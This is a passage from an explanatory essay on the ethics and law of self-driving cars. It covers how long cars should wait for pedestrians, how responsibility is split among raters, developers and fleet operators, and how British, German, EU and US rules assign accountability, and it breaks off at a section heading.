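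Here $p_0$ is the chance that the pedestrian steps out if the car sets off at once, $\tau$ describes how slowly that chance falls, and $h$ is how bad the fright is, measured in seconds of delay. The cost is lowest at $t = \tau \ln(hp_0/\tau)$. If $p_0$ is 10% and $\tau$ is 3 seconds, a passenger who thinks the fright is as bad as a minute's delay will want the car to wait about 2 seconds, while a pedestrian who thinks it is as bad as ten minutes' delay will want it to wait about 9 seconds.

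Experts can estimate $p_0$ and $\tau$ by watching crossings, and may notice that blind or elderly people need longer. They are also likely to catch some of the public's mistakes. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall notes that Moral Machine visitors suggested some unethical actions, such as putting dogs before criminals. But experts can't tell from their knowledge of traffic how many seconds other people should lose to spare someone a fright.

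The car's users have a good claim to choose settings that mainly affect them, such as the temperature, but a much weaker claim to choose $h$, because someone else bears most of the harm. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues also suggest that people become less willing to protect pedestrians when they imagine buying the car.

People exposed to the risk know things that others may not, such as what it is like to cross a road with poor eyesight while a car edges forward. That gives them a strong claim to take part in the decision. But if they alone decided, they could ignore the delay to a bus full of people behind the car.

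The general public includes passengers, pedestrians and the people on the bus. But most people can cross a road easily and may give little thought to those who can't. Averaging everyone's opinions would then reduce a minority's influence on the question that matters most to it.

A legislature has more authority than any survey because it can hold hearings and bind every company, and voters can remove its members. But it is slow. It can sensibly require cars to give way at a crossing, but not debate how many seconds they should wait, so it would have to leave that number to a regulator. Some people who use the crossing, such as children and foreign visitors, also have no vote.

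Each candidate therefore seems suited to a different part of the decision. Experts can supply the facts, and a legislature can decide who sets the number and within what limits. The public can help set $h$, with extra places on the panel for people who find crossing difficult.

One method Gabriel considers is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which is based on what people would choose if they did not know their own position, in this case whether they were the passenger or the pedestrian. Rawls's competent judge of 1951, who imagines every interest as their own, does something similar. If the two positions are equally likely, the sensible choice is to average the two values of $h$, which gives a wait of about 7.2 seconds. Averaging the two preferred waiting times gives only 5.5 seconds, so two people who agree to split the difference must still agree on which quantity to average.

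### Fixed limits and who sets them

Jiang and colleagues favour a hybrid, in which a model learns from people's judgements but fixed principles limit what it can do. At the crossing, a regulator might require a wait of at least 4 seconds, and a company could use people's ratings to choose any longer time. If the ratings came mainly from impatient passengers who preferred 2 seconds, the car would still wait for 4.

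Letting a machine learn from collected opinions within limits is the most promising approach, because the limits protect people from the crowd's worst mistakes and the learning handles details that no rule-writer could foresee. But limits are harder to enforce on a trained model than on written rules. If a developer removed age from a self-driving car's training data, the model might still learn to treat people differently by their posture or walking stick. A regulator would have to check how the car behaves as well as what data it uses.

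A limit can also prohibit too much. A car that waits longer for someone who walks slowly will tend to wait longer for older people. That seems desirable, and it doesn't conflict with rule 9, which concerns unavoidable accidents. A blanket ban on treating age groups differently might prevent it.

Rules also tend to become vague where people disagree most. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) note in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* that, under rule 9, victims may not be offset against one another, but programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission adds in its explanation that a car should neither always save its driver nor put the driver last. An engineer could use this guidance to defend several quite different ways of programming a car.

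Awad, Anderson and colleagues suggest using public opinion to decide when experts can't agree. Experts would choose which features a survey covers, the public would answer, and software would turn the answers into a rule that people can read. They tried this on 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, with about 15,500 answers from some 1,200 people. They summarise the resulting policy as sparing people who cross legally rather than those who don't.

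The full rule is less reassuring because it also depends on how many males, females and young people each option would spare, although the same paper says it is hard to argue against rule 9's ban on such distinctions. These features were in the rule because the researchers had included them in the dilemmas. At least the rule is readable, so a critic can find the problem. Experts also keep a lot of power in this example, since they decide which questions the public may answer and when there is a tie to break.

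The people who set the limits therefore need their own justification for them. Delphi's developers admit that some people may reject even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They point out that it excludes the views of anyone who supports slavery, but few people would object to that. A ban on ranking people by social status is nearly as easy to defend, since the surveys and the German commission agree on it. The 4-second minimum is much more open to dispute.

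Rawls's tests suggest how to handle limits like that one. People should be able to criticise a principle freely, compare it with their own judgements and still find it reasonable. A regulator would therefore publish the limit with its reasons and hear from the people it affects before imposing it. The regulator would also need to reconsider the limit in light of new evidence, such as reports from blind pedestrians that cars were still setting off before they felt safe to cross.

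## How responsibility divides among labellers, developers and deployers

A regulator can set a minimum waiting time at crossings, but someone must still be accountable when a car sets off too soon, and it may be hard to establish who. With the voting system built from the Moral Machine's data, the labellers, the researchers and a company that installed it could each truthfully say that others made most of the decision. About 1.3 million people contributed to the system's averaged weights, but none of them chose those weights. The researchers decided to average the answers but did not choose what people answered, and the company would have chosen neither the answers nor the method.

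### Many hands

This problem arose in government long before it arose in AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that because many officials contribute to a policy in many ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. This is known as the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organisation, and Thompson thinks both responses distort what responsibility means.

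*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) instead holds a person responsible if their act or failure to act helped cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. These criteria rule out many familiar excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" can't excuse anyone, because it would equally excuse whoever took their place. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An oil executive who rewards crews for finishing quickly can be responsible if they foresee that crews will probably skip some safety checks, even without knowing which ones.

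More people are to blame under these criteria than one might expect, but Thompson accepts that the harm can still be greater than the sum of what those people did wrong.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) retells one of her examples, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If the technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose while its display indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. It was hard to see who was responsible because the people who worked on the machine ranged from several programmers to company executives.

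*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning divides the work among more people. Different people may define the task, collect the data, choose the model, decide what counts as good performance and monitor the results. Many developers also start from a model that another company trained, which many people helped to build.

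### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to an outcome, some of them are responsible for it but are hard to identify, which is known as the problem of many hands. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who is responsible for what it does.

The argument starts from how we treat ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, we hold the operator responsible for what happens, because the operator could use the manual to control it. Otherwise, we hold the manufacturer responsible. In both cases we hold whoever had control responsible, and it would be unjust to blame someone who had none.

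Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns which terrain is easy to cross by storing pictures of the ground it has covered. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained after landing. So neither had enough control to be responsible. The same problem arises when a lift that learns strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up such machines, so it will face more and more harms for which it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

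The argument fits systems that keep learning while in use, such as the Mars vehicle and the lift, better than systems that stop learning before release. A developer that trains and tests a car's software, then releases a fixed version, has a chance to discover bad behaviour before the car is on the road. The developer still can't predict every output, but it has more control than the lift's manufacturer.

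### When blame falls on the nearest person

People are sometimes blamed for a system they only partly controlled. Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology, because the blame falls on its nearest human operator.

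Elish's first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Yet within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline, meaning the operators' error.

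The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people aboard in 2009, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots responded wrongly. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Elish also points to the US rules for certifying autopilots, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed.

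In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Elish objects that the driver became a moral crumple zone, blamed out of proportion to their control. A person in that position can still have done something wrong, and the driver may have been watching a television programme.

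Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, and relied mainly on official reports and American news coverage. The accidents show that an operator can end up with the blame, but not how often this happens or what most of the public thinks. In her own counterexample, the Therac-25, the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents. Operators seem most at risk of blame when an accident makes the news immediately and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

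A robotaxi has no driver to blame, but other people may be blamed instead. Elish notes that Google's early self-driving cars had a surprising number of rear-end collisions, nearly all officially the fault of the human driver behind. Perhaps the cars braked when local drivers didn't expect it. If so, the drivers behind became the moral crumple zone, blamed for misreading an unusual car. A pedestrian could be blamed in the same way.

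### Replies to the responsibility gap

One reply to Matthias is that people chose to build the machine and put it to use. Kiener (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, make a related point about AI agents that can delete a company's database. People defined what the agent was allowed to do, designed its training and authorised its use. Medsker and Virmani think the word "autonomous" hides these decisions. Engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without instructions at each step, but Kantian philosophers use the word for the ability to choose one's own moral principles, which no current AI system has.

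One of Matthias's own examples supports this reply. He describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers made it very unlikely to miss a tumour by accepting more false alarms. He says they did the best they could and can't justly be held responsible for its errors if everyone knew its limits. But accepting more false alarms was their decision, and they could explain and defend it even though they could not have predicted which healthy patients it would frighten. Developers who train a car on people's ratings make the same kind of decision when they choose how much needless braking to accept in order to avoid braking too late.

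This reply works for kinds of harm that someone should have expected. It is weaker for harms that nobody could have foreseen. It also doesn't settle how much responsibility each party has, so when several organisations are partly responsible, each can still blame the others.

Another reply is that someone can accept responsibility in advance. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) proposes "blank check" responsibility for military robots, under which a person of high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the robots do. This guarantees that someone can be held responsible, but it doesn't give that person any control over the machine. A company could give the role to a manager with no power to change anything, who would then become a moral crumple zone.

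Thompson's version avoids this by giving the role some power. An organisation would name overseers in advance to look for structural faults and correct them or recommend corrections. Overseers who neglect this work are to blame for their own failure, even if many other people contributed to the disaster. They must be independent and know the organisation well. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because people often learn how an organisation really works by depending on friends inside it.

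The third reply is that accountability requires someone who must answer for the harm, whether or not they are guilty. Building on the work of the political scientist Mark Bovens, Cooper and colleagues point out that the party who answers to a regulator or a court need not have caused the harm. It may be the party best able to explain what happened, or the one that can afford to compensate the victim. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Separating them makes the gap much smaller, because a company can owe an explanation and compensation even if no one there is to blame.

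Giving up on blame altogether carries a risk. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Thompson argues that this made its report a worse guide for future decision-makers, because fixing an organisation requires separating its structural faults from individuals' mistakes.

These replies are consistent with nobody being to blame for a truly unforeseeable harm, but they give no reason to think that a company can put a machine on the road without being accountable to anyone for what it does.

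### A robotaxi that yields too late

Suppose a developer trains its driving software in a city where pedestrians wait at the kerb until a car has clearly slowed down. It hires 500 local people through a labelling firm to rate video clips of possible manoeuvres, and tells them to deduct a point for needless braking. The raters sensibly treat braking for someone at the kerb as needless, because local pedestrians nearly always wait. The software learns to brake only when someone steps into the road.

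A separate company then licenses the software and runs robotaxis in a second city, where people step out and expect cars to stop. One of its cars is travelling at 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to respond, which uses up 5.5 metres. To stop in the remaining 9.5 metres, it has to brake at

$$\frac{11^2}{2 \times 9.5} \approx 6.4 \text{ m/s}^2$$

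which is about twice as hard as a comfortable stop. It stops in time, but the pedestrian jumps back, falls and breaks a wrist. A local driver would have slowed down on seeing someone at the kerb.

The car did not malfunction, and its behaviour would have seemed normal in the first city. To divide responsibility for the injury, we can ask how much control each party had over the value the car learned, what each knew about that value and its likely effects, how much each benefited, and whether each could correct the problem.

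Control and knowledge matter most for blame because they roughly match Thompson's two criteria. The power to correct matters most for deciding who must act now. Benefit is a poor guide to blame, since a passenger benefits from a quick journey without doing anything wrong, but it is a good reason to make a company bear the costs of a business it profits from. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar list for AI supply chains (contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm) but leaves out benefit.

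| Party | Control over the value | Knowledge | Benefit | Power to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | One of 500 people applying someone else's criteria | Knows local customs, but not where the cars will go | A small wage | None after submitting the ratings |
| Labelling firm | Recruits the raters the client asks for | Knows where they live | A fee | Can recruit different raters if asked |
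| Developer | Chooses the criteria, the city and the training method | Knows how the car learned, but may not know the second city | Licence fees | Can retrain the software |
| Fleet operator | Chooses where the cars drive | Sees complaints and hard stops, but not the training | Fares | Can slow the cars or suspend the service |

### Why the raters answer for little

If each rater scored 200 clips, one who refused to penalise early braking would have changed 200 of 100,000 scores, or 0.2%, which would hardly have affected the car. A small contribution isn't a complete excuse, since all 500 raters could offer it. Thompson would reject it for the same reason as "someone else would have", and the raters did help to cause the outcome.

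The labellers have a much better excuse in what they knew. Nobody told them the cars would drive in another city, and they weren't negligent in not asking. Their judgements were also reasonable for the streets they had in mind. Like many paid labellers, they had little freedom to depart from their instructions. After submitting the ratings, they couldn't find out what the car had learned or change it.

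A rater who clicks at random to finish sooner deserves some blame. But the developer and the labelling firm should expect some careless raters and check for them, just as an oil executive should expect some workers to skip safety checks.

It seems wrong to hold the 500 raters responsible as a group. Their ratings together shaped the car, but they never met or decided anything together. Blaming the group would also treat a rater who doubted the criteria the same as one who never thought about them. Medsker and Virmani warn that the myth of autonomous AI hides the workers behind it while exposing them to liability. A company could use the raters as a moral crumple zone, shifting blame onto them by saying that its car had merely learned what the public thinks.

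The labelling firm bears somewhat more responsibility. It should describe its raters truthfully, and it would be seriously at fault if it had sold their ratings as representative of pedestrians everywhere.

### Where the developer and the operator part

The developer had the most control over the value the car learned. It chose the criteria and the city, and could have hired raters elsewhere or tested the software on recordings from other places. So it should be responsible for how the car learned to yield, and for telling its customers which streets the ratings came from.

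The operator had no part in the training, but it chose to carry passengers in the second city. It should be accountable for checking that the cars suited that city and for how it ran them there. Although it couldn't retrain the software, it could have protected the pedestrian by reducing speeds near crossings or stopping the service.

The division of blame depends on who knew what before the injury. Suppose in the first month the cars made 30 hard stops for every 10,000 crossings they passed, compared with 4 in the first city. If the operator saw these figures and did nothing, it bears most of the blame for the broken wrist. If it sent them to the developer, and the developer replied that the software was working as designed, much of the blame moves to the developer. The operator keeps some because it could still have slowed the cars while it waited. If the developer had warned at the start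 that the software needed testing in each new city, and the operator skipped the test to launch sooner, the operator is again mainly at fault.

In all three versions, the operator should be the first to answer to the pedestrian, whoever legally has to pay in the end. The pedestrian can see whose car it was, but has no practical way to find out who rated the clips. The operator can then demand an explanation from the developer.

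The pedestrian isn't at fault for following the local custom. A company might still point out that the person stepped in front of a moving car, just as the drivers who ran into Google's cars officially caused those collisions. But the operator brought an unfamiliar way of driving to the city and could have studied the city's crossings before launching, while the pedestrian had no similar chance to study the car.

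Some companies, such as Waymo, both develop the software and run robotaxi services. They can't blame a supplier for how the car learned to yield, but the problem of many hands may reappear inside the company if one team collects the ratings and another chooses the next city. Thompson's remedy would be to name someone who must confirm that the ratings suit each new city and who can delay the launch. That person's pay should not depend on launching on time.

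### How supply chains break the flow of information

The developer and the operator could have prevented the injury by combining what each knew. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, explain why this often doesn't happen. In an algorithmic supply chain, several organisations each control part of a system, linked by data that flows between them, and usually no single organisation controls the whole chain. Even a home thermostat may depend on a weather service, which depends on thermometers that other people own.

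Each organisation also has what Cobbe and colleagues call an accountability horizon. It knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but often no one beyond that. The robotaxi operator knows the developer but may never have heard of the labelling firm. If the developer started from another company's general-purpose model, the operator may not know that, and that company may not know that its model now helps to drive cars.

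This makes risks difficult to assess in advance. It isn't alarming by itself that the raters live where pedestrians wait, or that pedestrians step out where the system is used. Only someone who knows both facts can see the danger, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many supply chains nobody knows enough about both how a system was made and how customers use it.

Companies benefit from some of this ignorance. Cobbe and colleagues describe how AI service providers write contracts that reject responsibility for what happens when customers use the service, while keeping the right to change or withdraw it. Companies also send labelling work to countries where labour is cheaper and the legal risks are lower. By Thompson's standard, a developer that arranged not to know who its raters were could not use that ignorance as an excuse.

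*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* distinguishes three ways in which a user can fail to learn of a risk. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential, a supplier may create it without realising, or it may arise only when several suppliers' work is combined. The robotaxi case is mostly of the third kind. The ratings suited the first city, and running robotaxis in the second was a reasonable plan, but combining the two was dangerous. Looking for one party that failed would therefore be misleading, and the paper argues that assigning the whole outcome to a single member of such a supply chain makes no legal sense.

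A partial remedy is to record, alongside the ratings, where the raters lived, what criteria they used and what kinds of street they saw. The operator could compare this record with its own city and send its figures on hard stops back to the developer. Cobbe and colleagues caution that such documents describe single stages and don't show how the organisations connect. They suggest that providers could also check who their customers are and what those customers intend to do, as banks do, but this lets providers see only a step or two further along the chain.

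Outsiders have even less information. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have done relatively little to document which organisations supply which others. A regulator investigating the broken wrist might have to ask the operator who the developer was, then ask the developer who hired the raters.

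## What the law asks of companies that run self-driving vehicles

An investigator looking into the broken wrist would start with the company that the law makes answerable for the car. That company differs between Great Britain, Germany, the European Union and the United States. Their laws also differ on how well the car must drive and whether anyone must disclose whose judgements it learned from, though hardly any of the rules address such disclosure directly.

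### One company to answer for each car

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for every self-driving vehicle that the government allows on the road to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances. A public register will record which company it is, so an injured pedestrian could look it up without knowing who built the software. On journeys where nobody in the vehicle is driving or ready to drive, a licensed operator must also watch for problems and respond to them.

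In the robotaxi example, the developer would probably be the self-driving entity and the fleet company the licensed operator. If a car breaks a traffic rule, the government can order the self-driving entity to stop it happening again, compensate road users or pay a penalty, unless the operator's failure to meet its own requirements was the whole cause. Apart from that exception, the company that vouched for the car is accountable for what the car learned. Compensation can cover "inconvenience or annoyance" as well as injury.

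Under the Act, a car breaks a traffic rule if a person driving the same way would have committed an offence or owed a penalty charge, assuming nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. A company therefore gains nothing by arguing that its car learned the manoeuvre from sensible people.

The Act also protects the "user-in-charge", a person who is in the car and could take control but isn't driving. They commit no offence as a result of how the car drives itself. This immunity generally ends if the car signals them to take over and the time allowed runs out. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that they have chosen to leave. After taking over, they still aren't guilty of an offence that results from what the car did earlier, unless their own driving falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This should stop the user-in-charge from becoming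 a moral crumple zone in most cases, though a handover could still lead to a dispute about who was driving badly.

These parts of the Act don't protect anyone yet, because the official text of June 2026 lists them as not in force. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The government can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described that statement as a draft on 27 November 2026, two days after MPs debated driverless vehicles.

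### What "careful and competent" leaves open

Parliament required the principles to aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government then had to decide whether the cars should be as safe as those drivers or safer. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, the Department for Transport chose the first option.

The department argues that a careful and competent driver is already safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. No higher standard has an agreed definition, and a stricter British one would go beyond the planned international rules, which could delay the cars and any reduction in deaths they bring. Critics replied that the standard isn't demanding even for human drivers. When the previous government proposed it, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. There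 was moderate support at six public workshops, although participants often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous.

Some respondents wanted a number instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department rejected this mainly because early fleets will be too small to test it. To see the difficulty, suppose careful drivers kill someone once every 200 million miles. If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as they are, its chance of driving $n$ million miles without a death is

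$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-n/200}$$

A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without killing anyone before a regulator could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as careful drivers. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates would take fewer miles, but a company seeking its first authorisation won't have much evidence of either kind from British roads.

The draft therefore sets out ten principles for how cars should behave. For example, they should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards and be predictable. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping that would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

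Under Principle 6, the one that deals with trade-offs between people, cars should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose a fleet cuts injuries to people in cars from 100 a year to 60, but raises injuries to cyclists by 25%, from 20 to 25. Total injuries fall from 120 to 85. The principle seems to count against this fleet, but it doesn't define "disproportionate", so the Transport Secretary would have to decide whether the increase qualifies. The Act requires the Transport Secretary only to have "particular regard" to the principles, which leaves some room to authorise a car that does poorly on one of them.

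Existing law settles some of the everyday conflicts. The Highway Code lets a driver cross solid white lines to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe, so the delivery truck is less of a dilemma in London than in San Francisco. But the draft doesn't specify how long a car should wait for a hesitant pedestrian. Under Principle 7, cars should be considerate around pedestrians, and a company whose raters wanted a 2-second wait could claim to meet that standard as easily as one whose raters wanted 9 seconds.

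### Whose driving the data may come from

Principle 10 comes closest to addressing where a car's values came from. Data "derived from human drivers" should represent comparable places, and British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and following the rules. Recordings of the San Francisco business owner who rolls through stop signs would fail on both counts. Data from a city where pedestrians always wait would also fail if the cars were going to drive in a city where pedestrians step out.

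It isn't clear that the principle covers training, though. Its heading concerns how companies design cars, but the sentence about data applies "when considering whether a vehicle travels safely". It more naturally reads as covering the evidence in an application, which would let a company train on any data as long as it tested on the right roads. The principle also mentions only drivers, and doesn't require the people paid to rate video clips to be representative or to include pedestrians. The department considered a principle on explainability but left it out, saying other parts of the framework could deal with it better.

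The UK government will have more power after something goes wrong, because Parliament has allowed it to demand information to investigate "whether, how or why" a car broke a traffic rule. "Why" plausibly covers the criteria that raters used. A company commits an offence if it fails to supply information that matters to safety when required, or if the safety information it gives is false. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

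Investigators can also give a company a notice requiring it to produce people for questioning, including anyone who has done paid work for it "in whatever capacity", even if they have no other connection with the UK. This could include a rater in another country whom the company paid directly. It is less clear whether it includes a rater who worked for a labelling firm. A rater who is named in the notice, knows about it and stays away without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. So a rater might have to explain what the labelling instructions were, though the Act doesn't make raters answerable for how the car drives.

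### Germany's ban on weighing people

Germany already has a law in force for "level four" vehicles, which can drive without human help under certain conditions. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes it as the first national framework for such vehicles. The 2021 law amended the Road Traffic Act, or *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). It divides duties between the manufacturer, the keeper and the person responsible for "technical supervision". The manufacturer assesses the risks and makes a binding declaration that the car meets the legal requirements. The keeper, typically the fleet company, maintains the car and provides the technical supervisor, who can switch off the self-driving system or approve a manoeuvre from a distance.

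The keeper is also liable to accident victims even when it is not at fault. In *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), the German parliament's research service concludes that this fully protects victims, but that insurers and manufacturers still need clarity about how to divide the cost. The pedestrian with the broken wrist could claim from the fleet without having to settle which company should pay.

German law handles the delivery truck differently from how Waymo does. A car that could continue only by breaking a traffic law must stop safely, suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. A person therefore decides whether to break the rule, whatever the model learned from other drivers. That person could also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, because they have to judge the situation from what the car shows them.

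Section 1e requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority, so it should hit a parked car rather than a person. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. This gives legal force to part of the German ethics commission's rule 9.

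The voting system built from the Moral Machine's data would break this law, because its averaged weights differ between executives and homeless people and between the young and the old. The law doesn't settle whether a car may hit one person to avoid five, because being one of five people is not obviously a personal characteristic.

### How a trained car could show that it complies

A self-driving car can learn to treat people differently by age or sex without anyone writing a rule for it. Section 1e requires a system that doesn't "provide for" such weighting, and a manufacturer might argue that its car complies because nobody added the weighting deliberately. That reading would allow a weighting learned from data even though the same weighting would be prohibited if programmed, so the car's behaviour is the better test.

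One way to test behaviour is to simulate 2,000 unavoidable crashes with an older person on the left and a child on the right, then exchange the two people and run the same crashes again. The measure is

$$\Delta = p_1 - p_2$$

where $p_1$ is the share of crashes in which the car steers left in the first run and $p_2$ is the share in the second. A car that ignores age should steer left equally often in both. If the shares are near 50% and the runs are independent, a gap of up to about 3 percentage points could easily be chance. With 20,000 crashes in each run, the test could detect gaps of about 1 point.

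A larger gap would still need explaining. The car's cameras may detect small people later, which is dangerous but doesn't mean that the car gives children's safety less weight. Or the car may predict that the child will run. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the transport ministry's regulation on approving these vehicles, requires cars to predict how people around them will move, and children do move differently. A tester could give both figures the same height and movements and vary only their faces and clothes, but this test would miss any response the car had learned to height or a walking stick.

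The test is also limited, like the ban, to situations where a collision is unavoidable. A car that always passes slightly closer to older people has therefore not clearly broken section 1e.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority can check a manufacturer's declaration by reinspecting an approved car at any time and by demanding documents, information and access to "software and algorithms". Manufacturers need its permission before using a modified version of the car, which presumably includes one with retrained driving software. This makes it hard to sell a car that keeps learning on the road, like Matthias's Mars vehicle. The regulation doesn't mention training data or labellers when it lists these powers, though an official could probably ask for details of both as necessary information.

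A local check might have helped in the robotaxi case. The responsible authority must approve each area where the cars will drive, and may do so only if the cars won't endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does. In the second city, the authority would have to compare the cars with drivers who slow down when they see someone at the kerb.

An injured person can also demand the driving data they need for a claim, such as the car's speed, braking and software version. These data would show that the car braked late, but not that its raters had treated early braking as a fault. There have been few chances to test these rules, because neither level-four cars nor the less automated level-three cars had reached German roads in significant numbers by May 2026.

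### Approval and compensation across Europe

Most countries outside North America use type approval, in which an authority approves a design before anyone sells it. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. They are not yet binding. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the participating countries object. It can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

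The regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for proving that its system is at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". According to the Department for Transport's summary, the manufacturer must have a system for managing safety, sound test methods, and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the car is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also monitor the cars in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists much the same requirements for a parallel set of UN rules. A good safety case might well discuss training data, but neither summary mentions a duty to disclose who labelled the data or what instructions they had.

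The European Union adopted its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles in 2022. Their ban on weighing people by personal characteristics closely resembles Germany's. They also forbid putting the lives of people inside the car ahead of those outside it, so a manufacturer couldn't sell the passenger-first car that many participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys wanted to buy. By May 2026, approval under these rules was still limited to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles.

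The EU's AI Act would be a better tool for finding out whose judgements a car learned. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must examine their data for bias, make sure the data suits the people and places concerned, and document how they labelled it. But the Act mostly leaves vehicles to vehicle law. The Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes future rules for approving vehicles. Until it does, the requirements don't bind carmakers directly. The Act affects some infrastructure more directly.

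The revised Product Liability Directive may also cover the labels. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and takes effect through each member state's own law. A car sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2028, though a substantial software update might bring it under the new ones.

The directive treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. In the robotaxi case, the pedestrian could argue that people are entitled to expect a car to slow down where local drivers do.

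Proving this could be difficult for someone who knows nothing about how the car learned. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A judge could therefore order a developer to hand over the raters' instructions, which may be the strongest power these rules give an injured person. This power is available only after the injury, and a pedestrian who was merely frightened would usually have no claim.

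### Who gets the ticket in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which have long concerned equipment, such as brakes and lights, rather than judgement in traffic. NHTSA, the federal regulator, can investigate and require a recall if it finds a safety defect, as it has been considering for Waymo's behaviour around school buses. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. These reports can reveal that a car behaves dangerously, but a company can put a car on the road without explaining whose driving the car learned from.

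States decide who may operate driverless cars and who is responsible for traffic offences. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the driver for the purpose of deciding whether the car broke a traffic law, even if that owner is a company far from the car. In California, police had nobody to ticket for the empty Waymo's illegal U-turn. Since July 2026, they have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

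California's notice mainly gives the department a record of what the cars do wrong, and it carries no fine. The department can restrict or suspend a company's permit, which is a much more serious threat to a large company than a fine meant for an individual driver. But a notice requires a traffic violation, so the pedestrian who disliked how soon a Waymo accelerated behind him would probably have none to report.

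### The Benavides verdict

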